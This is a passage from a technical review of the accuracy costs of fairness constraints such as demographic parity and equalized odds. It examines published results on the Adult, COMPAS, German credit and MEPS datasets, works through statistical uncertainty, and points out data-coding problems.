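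With the total number of positive predictions fixed, the correction consists of swaps, in which one person loses a positive prediction and another gains one. A swap that replaces a true positive with a false positive adds two errors, because the first person becomes a false negative and the second a false positive. An average accuracy loss of 1.1 points on Adult therefore means 0.55 fewer true positives per 100 people. This matches the study's average TPR loss of 2.3 points, since 23.9 of every 100 people have high incomes and 2.3% of 23.9 is 0.55. Goethals and colleagues give the share of swapped pairs as an upper bound on the accuracy loss, but the bound should be twice that share because each swap can add two errors.

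The share selected limits the number of swaps. If 2% of people have positive predictions, at most 2% can lose them and another 2% can gain them, so accuracy can't fall by more than four points. If a programme selects 60% of the people in Adult, it already includes most people who are likely to have a high income, whatever their sex, so most swaps exchange one low-income person for another. Goethals and colleagues find that the accuracy loss is usually largest near the share that an unconstrained classifier would select.

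Unlike accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) falls most when the share selected is low, on both Adult and COMPAS. When 5% of people are selected, losing 0.25 true positives per 100 people lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points but precision by 5. The average precision loss under parity is 2.5 points on Adult and 2.6 on COMPAS. Precision matters more than accuracy for a clinic with few appointments, because it measures the share of appointments that go to people who need them.

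The averages include many shares of people selected at which the correction can change little, so the accuracy loss at an ordinary cut-off is probably larger than the average. The averages also differ from the accuracy cost defined earlier, because here the uncorrected model must select the same share of people as the corrected one, even when another share would be more accurate.

A model with a large initial gap can sometimes reach parity with little loss. At one of the selection shares on Adult, the uncorrected model treated men and women very unequally, yet enforcing parity barely changed its precision. Parity at one cut-off also doesn't guarantee parity at others. When Goethals and colleagues varied the share selected by three AIF360 methods on Adult, the parity gap varied widely.

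### COMPAS

| Study | Base model | Method | Constraint | Accuracy | Gap | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 66.6% → 62.0% | Signed average: 20.3 → 0.2 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | Random forest | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 66.2% → 62.3% | Signed average: 14.9 → 0.5 | About 100 |
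| Arévalo and Oliva | XGBoost | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 66.2% → 62.4% | Signed average: 15.0 → 0.4 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Reject option | Probably parity | 66.6% → 65.4% | Parity: 23.6 → 2.2 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Counterfactual averaging | None directly | 66.6% → 66.5% | Parity: 23.6 → 16.3 | About 100 |
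| Jiang and Dobriban | Neural network | Linear post-processing, slack 0.05 | Demographic parity | 68% → 67% | Parity: 28 → 6 | 50 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | Neural network | Linear post-processing, slack 0.05 | Equalized odds | 68% → 67% | TPR: 27 → 9; FPR: 19 → 4 | 50 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | Neural network | Their own method, slack 0.05 | Four constraints at once | 68% → 61% | Parity: 28 → 5 | 50 |
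| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Reweighing | None directly | 66.9% → 66.2% | TPR: 18.8 → 17.9 | 10 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Projected boosting, slack 0.25 | Equal opportunity, on training weights | 66.9% → 66.9% | TPR: 18.8 → 18.8 | 10 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Projected boosting, slack 0.10 | Equal opportunity, on training weights | 66.9% → 66.0% | TPR: 18.8 → 16.9 | 10 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost as baseline | Exponentiated gradient | Equal opportunity | 66.9% → 58.6% | TPR: 18.8 → 5.0 | 10 |
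| Goethals and colleagues | XGBoost | Group thresholds | Demographic parity | 1.7 points lost on average | Not reported → about 0 | 1 |
| Goethals and colleagues | XGBoost | Group thresholds | Equal opportunity | 0.8 points lost on average | Not reported → about 0 | 1 |

The last two rows probably predict a different outcome from the others. Goethals and colleagues call their target "low risk" and report a difference of 24.6 points between the base rates of Black and White defendants. In ProPublica's data on the same 5,278 people, about 52% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested within two years, a difference of 13 points. The larger difference closely matches the gap between the shares of each group that the COMPAS tool rated as low risk. The tool's rating would also be easier to predict than rearrest, which would explain the model's high AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the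 probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one.) The losses of 1.7 and 0.8 points therefore shouldn't be read as the accuracy lost to fairness when predicting rearrest.

Asiaee and Aryan's method hardly changes the gap on COMPAS. At a slack of 0.10, it narrows the difference in TPR by 1.9 points, but the standard deviation of that difference across splits is more than four points. The method loses 0.9 points of accuracy for almost no improvement in the gap. They suggest that the groups and base rates in COMPAS are more balanced than in Adult, so the constraint on the training weights has less to change.

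### Why equalized odds costs 4.6 points in one study and 1 in another

With logistic regression, Arévalo and Oliva's equalized-odds method loses 4.6 points of accuracy on COMPAS. Jiang and Dobriban's figures show a loss of about one point for the same constraint, but their accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so the true loss could be between almost zero and two points.

Most of the difference seems to come from the method. Arévalo and Oliva applied the reject option to the same logistic regression and lost only 1.2 points, and the signed average still fell to 1.2 points and the parity gap to 2.2. Individual splits vary more, and in a typical one the signed average would be about six points from zero with the reject option and four with the equalized-odds method. Even so, a small difference in the remaining gap can't account for a loss nearly four times as large.

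Arévalo and Oliva say their equalized-odds method adjusts thresholds, but the size of the accuracy loss fits random label flipping better. Suppose two equal-sized groups have base rates of 57% and 43% and share one ROC curve. The most accurate cut-offs give the first group a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 50%, and the second group a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 20%. The model is then 67.1% accurate in both groups.

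Choosing at random between those two cut-offs gives everyone a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 35%, which satisfies equalized odds with 65% accuracy. If only the yes-or-no predictions are available, the best rates both groups can reach are a TPR of 61.5% and an FPR of 38.5%, and accuracy drops to 61.5%. Score thresholds therefore lose 2.1 points of accuracy and label flipping loses 5.6, with the same model and constraint.

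Another part comes from slack, the amount of inequality each method allows. Arévalo and Oliva's method aims for exact equality, while the method in Jiang and Dobriban's test leaves differences of 9 and 4 points, or 6.5 on average. Using Arévalo and Oliva's corrected model for a random 69% of people and the original for the rest would leave a similar average gap and lose about 3.2 points of accuracy. On this rough estimate, slack accounts for 1.4 of the 4.6 points.

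The base model matters less here. The loss is 3.9 points with the random forest and 3.8 with XGBoost, and all three models start between 66% and 67% accuracy. Logistic regression probably loses more because it starts with a larger gap, a signed average of 20 points compared with 15 for the other two.

### The best possible accuracy under four constraints

Jiang and Dobriban also give a benchmark of 62% for the best possible accuracy on COMPAS under four simultaneous constraints, each with a slack of 0.05: demographic parity, equal TPR, equal FPR, and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be equally reliable in each group. Arévalo and Oliva's equalized-odds result is also 62%, but the benchmark is not the limit under equalized odds alone.

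Predictive parity conflicts with the other three constraints. When Jiang and Dobriban enforced only demographic parity, the difference in precision between Black and White defendants grew from 7 to 15 points. If two groups have different base rates and the model selects the same share of each, its positive predictions will usually be less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. Satisfying all four constraints therefore requires less informative predictions, and even the benchmark loses six points.

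Jiang and Dobriban calculate the benchmark by choosing each group's TPR and FPR on the test data, which no usable method can do. Their method chooses them on separate data and reaches 61% accuracy, so only about one of the seven points it loses is avoidable with this neural network's scores. Of two older methods, one kept 63% accuracy but left a parity gap of 26 points. The other reduced the average gap to 5 points, but its accuracy was only 50% and its gaps varied greatly between splits.

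### How close existing methods are to the limit

Agarwal and colleagues introduced exponentiated gradient in 2018 and tested it on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, with logistic regression and gradient boosting as base models. They found that most of the methods they compared could greatly reduce the differences between groups with little loss of accuracy. This was an early sign that the constraints might reduce accuracy on these datasets much less than one would expect from the base rates.

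Wang and colleagues distinguish aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data and limits the accuracy possible at a given fairness gap, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from choices made in building the model. They measure epistemic discrimination as the difference between the model's accuracy and that limit.

To estimate the limit, they work with the rates of each prediction among people with a given group and label. For two groups and two classes, that is only eight numbers. The procedure has three steps:

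1. Find the rates that give the highest accuracy while satisfying the equalized odds limit and all other constraints collected so far.
2. Check whether any classifier could produce these rates from the available inputs, and find the condition that they violate most.
3. Add that condition to the list and start again.

If the procedure stops early, some conditions are missing, so the estimate is too high. Wang and colleagues ran up to 20 rounds on each dataset.

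Exponentiated gradient and FairProjection, a post-processing method that changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, were the only two methods that nearly reached the limit on both datasets. Wang and colleagues applied both to a nearly optimal classifier. In a second comparison, they started from an ordinary random forest and also tested three post-processing methods that allow only exact equality. The best methods still came close to the limit.

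Wang and colleagues conclude that little is left to gain from new methods that only improve accuracy at a given gap on clean versions of these datasets. A survey they cite had already counted nearly 400 methods. The conclusion is convincing for equalized odds when data are plentiful, but less so for small samples, because the comparison excluded sampling error.

Exponentiated gradient therefore nearly reaches the limit in one study but does no better than a constant prediction on Adult in another. Asiaee and Aryan used one-split trees as the weak learners for boosting. If they also used a single such tree as the classifier inside exponentiated gradient, that would explain much of the difference between the studies. A single split may not isolate any group in which most people have a high income. Each tree would then predict a low income for everyone, and so would a mixture of them.

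*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the base model more directly. It used mathematical optimization to find the most accurate small decision tree that satisfies a fairness constraint, and compared it with more complex models at the same remaining gap. It measured complexity as the smallest number of parameters needed to make one prediction, which is the number of nodes for a tree and the total across all trees for a random forest.

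On average over several benchmark datasets, the best complex models were 4.2 points more accurate than the small trees. That gap is several times the accuracy lost by enforcing parity with good thresholds, so a study that compares a fair tree with an unconstrained forest may mostly be measuring the accuracy lost by using a simple model. The trees' one advantage was that they consistently reached almost full parity, while the other methods rarely did.

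### Which constraint costs less, and what base rates predict

For a perfect predictor, demographic parity would lower accuracy by the smaller group's share times the difference in base rates, and equalized odds would not lower it. The table compares these predicted losses with the measured ones. The COMPAS prediction uses the 13-point difference in rearrest rates and a 40% share for White defendants.

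| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: predicted cost | 6.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Parity: measured cost | About 1 point | About 1 point |
| Equalized odds: predicted cost | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds: measured cost with post-processing for exact equality | 2.5 to 2.8 points | 3.8 to 4.6 points |
| Equalized odds: measured cost with adjusted cut-offs | Not measured on Adult; about 1 point on ACSIncome | About 1 point |

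The measured accuracy losses under demographic parity are the 1.1-point average from Goethals and colleagues, Zhao and Gordon's 0.9-point loss on Adult, and the losses from the reject option and linear post-processing on COMPAS. All except the first leave a small parity gap. Even so, the predicted loss for parity is about five times too high on both datasets, and the predicted loss for equalized odds is too low.

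Goethals and colleagues tested the reasons by changing one property of Adult at a time. In these tests, they measured cost as the loss of precision when the share of people selected is held fixed.

| Change to the data | Effect on the cost of parity and equal opportunity |
|---|---|
| Smaller difference in base rates | Lower, especially for parity |
| Random noise in everyone's inputs | Lower |
| Random noise in women's inputs only | Higher, especially for equal opportunity |
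| Fewer women in the data | Lower |

Base rates therefore affect the accuracy loss in the direction theory predicts. But a prediction based on base rates alone is too high because, as the second row shows, swapping two people loses less accuracy when the model is less certain about everyone. The third row shows why equalizing error rates lowers accuracy when one group is harder to predict.

On COMPAS, the logistic regression's parity gap of 23.6 points is much wider than the difference in rearrest rates, because so many defendants have uncertain scores near the cut-off that a modest difference in predicted risk changes many decisions. Reversing those decisions also adds few errors. The reject option closes 21.4 points of the gap, which requires changing at least 8.6% of predictions if White defendants make up 40% of the data. Since accuracy falls by 1.2 points, each change adds at most 0.14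 errors on average.

Neither constraint clearly lowers accuracy more than the other on COMPAS. Both lower it by about one point in Jiang and Dobriban's test, probably because they require almost the same thing of a weak model. Under equalized odds, the parity gap is TPR minus FPR, multiplied by the difference in base rates. TPR minus FPR is about 0.33 for a model that is right about two thirds of the time, so the gap is only about four points. Arévalo and Oliva's three models have parity gaps of 2.7 to 3.5 points after equalized-odds post-processing. In Jiang and Dobriban's test, the parity constraint even left smaller differences in error rates than the equalized odds constraint did.

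The two constraints differ more on Adult. After equalized-odds post-processing, a parity gap of 9.1 points remains with logistic regression and 10.6 with XGBoost, roughly half of the difference in base rates. (The paper's figure for the random forest is identical to its figure before post-processing, which looks like a copying error.) Equalized odds therefore requires a smaller change than parity in the shares of men and women with positive predictions, so it should reduce accuracy less if the method is efficient.

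In the thresholds test, the weaker constraint of equal opportunity reduces accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for parity. No comparison here uses the same method for both parity and full equalized odds on Adult. The one that does so on ACSIncome shows no difference after rounding. Arévalo and Oliva's post-processing loses 2.8 points under equalized odds, but this doesn't show that equalized odds reduces accuracy more than parity, because the 1.1-point figure for parity comes from a more efficient method.

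## Measured costs on German credit and MEPS

Most of the accuracy losses on Adult and COMPAS are between zero and five points. Losses of that size are harder to interpret on German credit and MEPS. German credit has so few rows that noise can hide a loss of one or two points. MEPS has more rows, but few people in it are high users of care. Predicting low use for everyone is therefore 82.8% accurate, and a good model is only three or four points better.

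### What a test set of 300 people can show

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For a model with true accuracy p and n test people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 30% test set from German credit has 300 people, so at 75% accuracy the result is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from about 70% to 80%, and its lower end is the accuracy of predicting good credit for everyone.

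For a gap between two groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

and the smaller group contributes most of it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men in German credit under the usual coding of sex, which is unreliable for reasons given below. A 30% test set would have about 93 of these women and 207 of the men. The table assumes the same rate in both groups.

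| Measure | People in the test set | Assumed rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 300 | 75% | 2.5 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 207 men, 93 women | 75% | 5.4 points |
| True positive rate (TPR) gap | 150 men, 60 women with good credit | 85% | 5.5 points |
| False positive rate (FPR) gap | 57 men, 33 women with bad credit | 50% | 10.9 points |

The equalized odds gap is the larger of the last two gaps, so it is especially noisy. Even a model with equal error rates in the whole population would show an average gap of about nine points or more on test sets of this size.

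A loss of accuracy is somewhat easier to measure, because both models can use the same test set and only the people for whom their predictions differ affect the result. Suppose the constraint changes 30 of the 300 predictions, making 18 correct predictions wrong and 12 wrong ones correct. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Two equally accurate models whose predictions differ for 30 people would produce a split at least this uneven 36% of the time.

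A single train-test split of German credit is too small to reliably detect an accuracy cost of one or two percentage points. If the two models' predictions differ for 10% of people, a researcher needs about 2,000 test people for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point cost at the 5% significance level, and about 7,800 for a one-point cost. German credit has 1,000 people in total. Repeating the split helps, but the test people still come from the same 1,000. Even with a test prediction for all of them, the standard error of the cost would be about one point.

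### Measured costs on German credit

Asiaee and Aryan trained their boosting method and the competing methods on 80% of the data, tested them on the remaining 200 people, and repeated this for ten splits. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the splits, with groups defined by recorded sex.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy cost | TPR gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, unconstrained | 74.5% ± 2.6 | none | 9.7 ± 4.9 |
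| Reweighing | 74.9% ± 2.5 | −0.4 points | 5.7 ± 3.1 |
| Projected boosting, slack 0.25 | 73.3% ± 1.8 | 1.2 points | 4.6 ± 4.2 |
| Projected boosting, slack 0.10 | 73.5% ± 1.6 | 1.0 point | 6.3 ± 4.7 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 70.0% ± 0.0 | 4.5 points | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

AdaBoost's accuracy varies by 2.6 points between splits, about as much as randomly choosing 200 test people would produce alone. If the ten splits were independent, the 1.2-point drop in accuracy would have a standard error of about one point. The splits share some people, so this figure is rough, but the table is weak evidence that projected boosting reduces accuracy at all.

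The remaining gaps are just as hard to rank. Each test set has about 40 women and 100 men with good credit, so a model with equal true positive rates in the population would still show an average gap of around five points. Reweighing and both versions of projected boosting are close to that. One version of projected boosting has a gap 1.1 points lower than reweighing, and the other has a gap 0.6 points higher. These differences don't support Asiaee and Aryan's claim that their method reaches a substantially lower gap than reweighing on German credit.

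Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, ran an unconstrained logistic regression 30 times, with groups defined by recorded sex. The model was 75% accurate. The demographic parity gap was 11.8 points (standard deviation 6.3), and the true positive rate gap was 7.9 points (standard deviation 5.0).

The table also shows how noise inflates an average gap. The two groups' average false positive rates differ by 11.7 points, but the average gap is 17.8 points, probably because it is a mean of absolute values.

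Chowdhry and colleagues tested the differences between the groups with a t-test and found a p-value below one in a million for the true positive rates. The test treats the 30 runs as independent samples, but they all use the same 1,000 people. If the model had made one test prediction per person, the 6.9-point difference between the average rates would have a standard error of about 3.0 points and a p-value of about 0.02.

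They then searched for better combinations of accuracy and fairness with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes the model's weights at random and keeps the best results. Along the resulting frontier, the parity gap never exceeded 2 points and the TPR gap 0.07 points, so they concluded that neither constraint involves a significant trade-off. But after 50,000 iterations, such an algorithm can fit chance patterns in the data it searches. In a test set of 200, one changed prediction for a woman with good credit moves her group's TPR by 2.5 points, so a gap of 0.07 points is almost no evidence about the gap among future applicants. They did find a trade-off for the false positive rate, which equalized odds also constrains. As accuracy rose from 70%, about what a constant prediction achieves, to 72%, the gap in false positive rates grew from zero to 7 points.

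In *FairContrast*, Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) define the groups by age, with a cut-off at 25. Their method trains a neural network to give similar internal representations to selected pairs of people. It pairs each older person who has good credit with a younger person who does too, and everyone else with someone of the same age group and credit label. They report the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs.

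| Method | Accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 78.5% | 31.3 points |
| FairContrast, supervised version | 78.0% | 1.0 point |
| Training on copies with the age group switched | 78.0% | 6.6 points |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 69.5% | 2.4 points |
| Adversarial forgetting | 68.0% | 9.6 points |

FairContrast nearly closes the parity gap and loses only 0.5 points of accuracy. The 30-point reduction in the gap is far too large to be noise, but the accuracy loss is much less certain because the table reports no spread. Most of the table's accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of 200 people. If so, the loss amounts to one fewer correct prediction. Such a test set would include only about 38 younger people, so even a perfectly fair model would come within one point of parity only about a tenth of the time.

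### Perfect fairness at 70% accuracy

Several methods reach a small gap on German credit at about 70% accuracy. A lender could get the same accuracy and no gap by approving everyone. In Asiaee and Aryan's test, exponentiated gradient does no better than approving everyone, and in Tayebi and colleagues' test, the last two methods do slightly worse.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* applied learned fair representations to the full German credit dataset, and the method changed all 1,000 labels to good credit. This removed the gap in labels between men and women, but it also left a model unable to learn from the labels who repays a loan. Optimized pre-processing, which changes inputs and labels at random while limiting the distortion, left 694 positive labels and reduced the gap from 7.5 to 5.2 points.

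A loss of accuracy should therefore be compared with the model's lead over a constant prediction. AdaBoost's lead is 4.5 points, so a loss of 1.2 points removes about a quarter of it. On Adult, where a good model leads by nine points or more, the same loss would remove about an eighth.

### Why German credit can't give results by sex

German credit records sex and marital status in one column. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the original documentation is wrong to treat every code in this column as referring to only one sex. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) includes her correction, in which code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. Nobody can separate these men and women, because the data contain no other record of their sex. The code table also doesn't list widows in any female category.

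The 310 "women" in the usual version are the people with code 2, so they include single men. Any single women must have one of the codes that the old documentation assigns to men. Chowdhry and colleagues noticed that their data included no single women, but took this as a bias in the dataset rather than a coding error.

The accuracy figures and the measured gaps between people with code 2 and everyone else remain correct. A study can still use these groups to check whether an algorithm reduces a gap, but its results don't show how the model treats women. If half of the 310 people with code 2 are women, the group's base rate of 64.8% could mean that anywhere from 30% to 100% of those women had good credit, depending on the rate among the single men. Equalizing the two coded groups could even widen the gap between men and women.

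Another coding error is harmless by comparison. The original documentation reverses the column for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Fabris and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect numerical results, because a model can learn equally well from a reversed column. But the merged code in the sex column has lost information, and they call experiments that extract sex from that column "noisy at best".

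Researchers still use sex as the sensitive attribute in German credit. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) extracts it from the column that combines sex with marital status, and Asiaee and Aryan's 2026 paper also uses it. A study that needs the dataset can use age instead, which has its own column.

The oversampling of bad credits also affects the accuracy cost. Suppose a constraint lowers the true positive rate by 2 points and the false positive rate by 4. With 70% good credits, accuracy falls by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 points. If 95% of customers had good credit, it would fall by 1.7 points. Even a precise measurement on these 1,000 people would therefore not give the accuracy loss for the bank's actual customers.

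### How a rare outcome changes the cost on MEPS

Narla measured accuracy losses of 7.1 to 13.3 points on MEPS, which are larger than either constraint requires. Predicting low use for everyone satisfies both constraints exactly and is only 3.1 points less accurate than the best unconstrained model. At least 4 points of the smallest loss and 10 points of the largest must therefore have another cause.

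The main cause is probably the change of objective described earlier, from plain to balanced accuracy. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes that the scores of high and low users follow two normal curves with the same spread and centres 1.42 standard deviations apart, which makes the best accuracy 85.9%, the same as in Narla's test. The table compares two cut-offs, both without a fairness constraint.

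| | Cut-off for plain accuracy | Cut-off for balanced accuracy | Low use predicted for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 35% | 76% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 24% | 0% |
| Share predicted to be high users | 9% | 33% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 76.1% | 82.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 76% | 50% |

Changing the cut-off lowers accuracy by 9.8 points, which is near the middle of Narla's range. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the constraint itself may have caused very little of the measured loss.

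The less accurate model may be more useful. If a clinic uses it to choose people for extra care management, the balanced cut-off identifies 76% of the high users instead of 35%. It also selects almost four times as many people, most of whom don't need the programme. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the programme and the harm of missing someone, neither of which accuracy measures.

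### The eight-domain study

Narla tested whether one fairness method works equally well in different settings. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care, education, and a collection of fairness datasets. Two used the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. Narla trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting with default settings, then applied Fairlearn's group thresholds, once for demographic parity and once for equalized odds.

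The MEPS data are the 15,830 cleaned rows of panel 19, with race as the sensitive attribute. Narla used 41 inputs and excluded the visit counts in the original file because their sum determines the label.

Fairlearn's method sometimes makes random decisions near a cut-off, so Narla at first got different results from identical runs. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable, but another seed or split could still give different numbers. The table shows the gap that each constraint targets, in percentage points.

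| Model | Parity gap, before → after | Equalized odds gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.9 → 1.3 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 5.3 → 7.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |

The parity constraint clearly worked for logistic regression and gradient boosting, but the random forest's gap almost tripled. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data, where the forest was 99.6% accurate. When predictions are nearly perfect and base rates differ, parity requires many extra positive predictions in the group with the lower base rate, so the cut-off for that group probably had to fall to a very low score. New people's scores are less extreme, so many more of them would be above such a cut-off. With the held-out thresholds described earlier, the forest's gap instead fell from 8.6 to 3.7 points.

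The equalized odds results are much less clear. If the test set was a fifth of the data, as it was for COMPAS, it had about 3,170 people but only about 545 high users. The standard error would be about 0.6 points for accuracy. For the TPR gap, it would be about 4 points if the high users were split evenly between the two racial groups and the model found half of them. Narla describes the changes for logistic regression and gradient boosting as improvements of 12% and 30%, but they are reductions of only 0.4 and 1.7 points. The random forest's increase of 1.8 points is equally uncertain.

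Across the eight evaluations, the parity constraint usually narrowed gaps that started above 20 points and usually widened those that started below 5. Narla suggests checking the initial gap before applying thresholds. MEPS is the only dataset with an initial gap between 5 and 20 points, so there is little evidence of the gap size below which thresholds stop being useful.

### Other results on MEPS

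In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt test group thresholds on the larger MEPS extract, among other datasets. The extract has 49,075 records and three groups. They trained models on 23,380 records from panels 19 and 20, validated them on another 10,020 from the same panels, and tested them on the 15,675 records of panel 21. Testing on a later panel is closer to real use than testing on a random split, because a health provider has to apply its model to people who join later.

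As on the census data, no other model did better than the most accurate one with group thresholds, but the wide confidence intervals make this weaker evidence. If about 17% of the test records belong to high users, the three groups contain around 2,700 of them in total. Even if these were split equally, a true positive rate of 50% would give the difference in that rate between any two groups a standard error of about 2.4 points. Cruz and Hardt call for more research on when group thresholds stop being the best method.

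*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* adds a fairness penalty to the training of a small neural network. On MEPS, the unconstrained network is about 86.6% accurate. Weak and moderate penalties barely change its accuracy, with the weakest raising it slightly, but strong penalties visibly lower it. The framework measures fairness by ratios of predicted probabilities, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost at a given demographic parity or equalized odds gap. On German credit, the unconstrained network is about 80% accurate, but its accuracy changes erratically as the penalty increases, which the paper attributes to the small sample.

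Its results call for some caution. The network is 96.6% accurate on COMPAS, where most studies reach only 66% to 69%, so its inputs there probably reveal the label. Its accuracy on MEPS is close to Narla's and gives no sign of this problem. In the case studies on COMPAS and MEPS, the chosen model is the fairest one whose accuracy is within five points of the unconstrained model's. On MEPS, this rule would accept a model with 81.6% accuracy, which is worse than predicting low use for everyone.

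## Results when many methods are compared at once

Most of the studies above test a handful of methods, often including one their authors invented. Larger comparisons put many methods through the same procedure, which gives a better picture of how a typical method performs. Chen and colleagues ran one that covers all four datasets and a fifth, Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank subscribed to a deposit. They applied 17 methods to eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with one sensitive attribute: Adult and COMPAS each by sex and by race, German credit by sex and by age, MEPS by race, and Bank Marketing by age.

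The researchers trained seven types of model for each task: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method ran on only six tasks, which leaves 938 combinations of method, task and model. They repeated each combination 50 times, each time with a new random split into 70% training and 30% test data.

The comparison is less varied than it appears from these numbers. Three of the methods appear in two or three versions that differ only in the measure they optimize, so there are 12 distinct methods. The four neural networks, which differ only in layer width, account for more than half of the results.

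### How often accuracy fell and gaps narrowed

| Result, compared with the unconstrained model | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell significantly | 66% |
| Demographic parity gap narrowed significantly | 59% |
| Equal opportunity gap narrowed significantly | 52% |
| Average of the true and false positive rate gaps narrowed significantly | 50% |
| Gap in overall error rates narrowed significantly | 24% |

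Averaged across the four fairness measures, the gap between groups narrowed in 46% of combinations. Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds requires equal overall error rates, and excluding the fourth measure, which compares those rates, raises the average to 54%.

Chen and colleagues also report that both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. This figure is counted differently, by comparing each run with the average unconstrained model, without a significance test, across 15 pairings of a fairness measure with a performance measure. A method that changed nothing would appear to make both worse about a quarter of the time by chance, because its accuracy would be below average in half of the runs and its fairness gap above average in half. The overall 25% is therefore weak evidence of harm. Results for individual methods are more informative. One version of calibrated equalized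 odds, a post-processing method that changes some output labels, made both worse in 68% of cases.

Some of these failures involve a constraint that the method wasn't set to target. When the reject option was set to target demographic parity, the parity gap and accuracy both got worse in only 1.3% of cases, but the average error-rate gap and accuracy both got worse in 22.6% of the same runs.

### How small a significant loss can be

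"Significant" here refers to a Mann–Whitney test on the two sets of 50 runs, so the 66% is a measure of how often accuracy fell reliably, not how far. With 50 runs, even a tiny loss can be significant. Chen and colleagues also report effect sizes. They divide the loss by the spread between runs and call the effect large if the result is at least 0.8. On a big dataset the spread is small, so a small loss can be a "large" effect.

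The next table estimates these thresholds. It assumes that accuracy varies between runs only because different people end up in the test set.

| Dataset | People in the test set | Assumed accuracy | Smallest significant loss | Smallest "large" loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13,567 | 85% | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |
| MEPS | 4,749 | 86% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| COMPAS | 1,850 | 67% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
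| German credit | 300 | 75% | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

A loss of 0.3 percentage points would count as large on Adult but would usually go undetected on German credit. A count of such results across datasets therefore doesn't correspond to a loss of any fixed size.

### The losses in percentage points

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, report accuracies and gaps for eight conventional methods on Adult, COMPAS and a Taiwanese dataset of credit card defaults, which is unrelated to German credit. Four of the methods are new here:

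- FairMask replaces each person's recorded sensitive attribute with one predicted from the other inputs.
- LTDD uses linear regression to find the parts of each input that are associated with the sensitive attribute, and removes them.
- MAAT combines a model trained for performance with one trained for fairness.
- MirrorFair combines the original model with one trained on a copy of the data in which everyone's sensitive attribute is switched.

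The table shows results for Adult by sex and COMPAS by race, averaged over four model types and three random splits. The gaps are in percentage points, and the error-rate gap is the average of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Adult: error-rate gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 84.9% | 18.1 | 8.6 | 64.6% | 25.7 |
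| FairMask | 84.9% | 17.6 | 7.9 | 63.9% | 16.1 |
| MirrorFair | 84.7% | 13.0 | 4.3 | 64.4% | 17.3 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 3.7 | 64.3% | 5.4 |
| LTDD | 84.4% | 13.3 | 8.2 | 65.0% | 11.4 |
| MAAT | 84.4% | 10.2 | 4.3 | 64.4% | 12.9 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 11.7 | 65.3% | 13.4 |
| Equalized-odds label flipping | 82.6% | 10.5 | 2.6 | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| Reject option | 77.6% | 3.6 | 11.8 | 63.8% | 4.8 |

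The eight methods lose an average of 1.5 points of accuracy on Adult, but six of them lose less than one point. Label flipping and the reject option account for four fifths of the total loss. Label flipping loses 2.3 points on Adult and 4.1 on COMPAS, close to what Arévalo and Oliva measured for equalized-odds post-processing. With only three splits, differences of less than a point on COMPAS may be noise.

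The reject option's 7.3-point loss of accuracy on Adult is weak evidence of how much fairness reduces accuracy. Its balanced accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.1%, which suggests that the method was
 serving a different objective, as described earlier. The same thing probably happened in the larger comparison by Chen and colleagues, where one version of the reject option ranked second of 17 for balanced accuracy and eleventh for plain accuracy, so some of the 66% reflects a change of objective.

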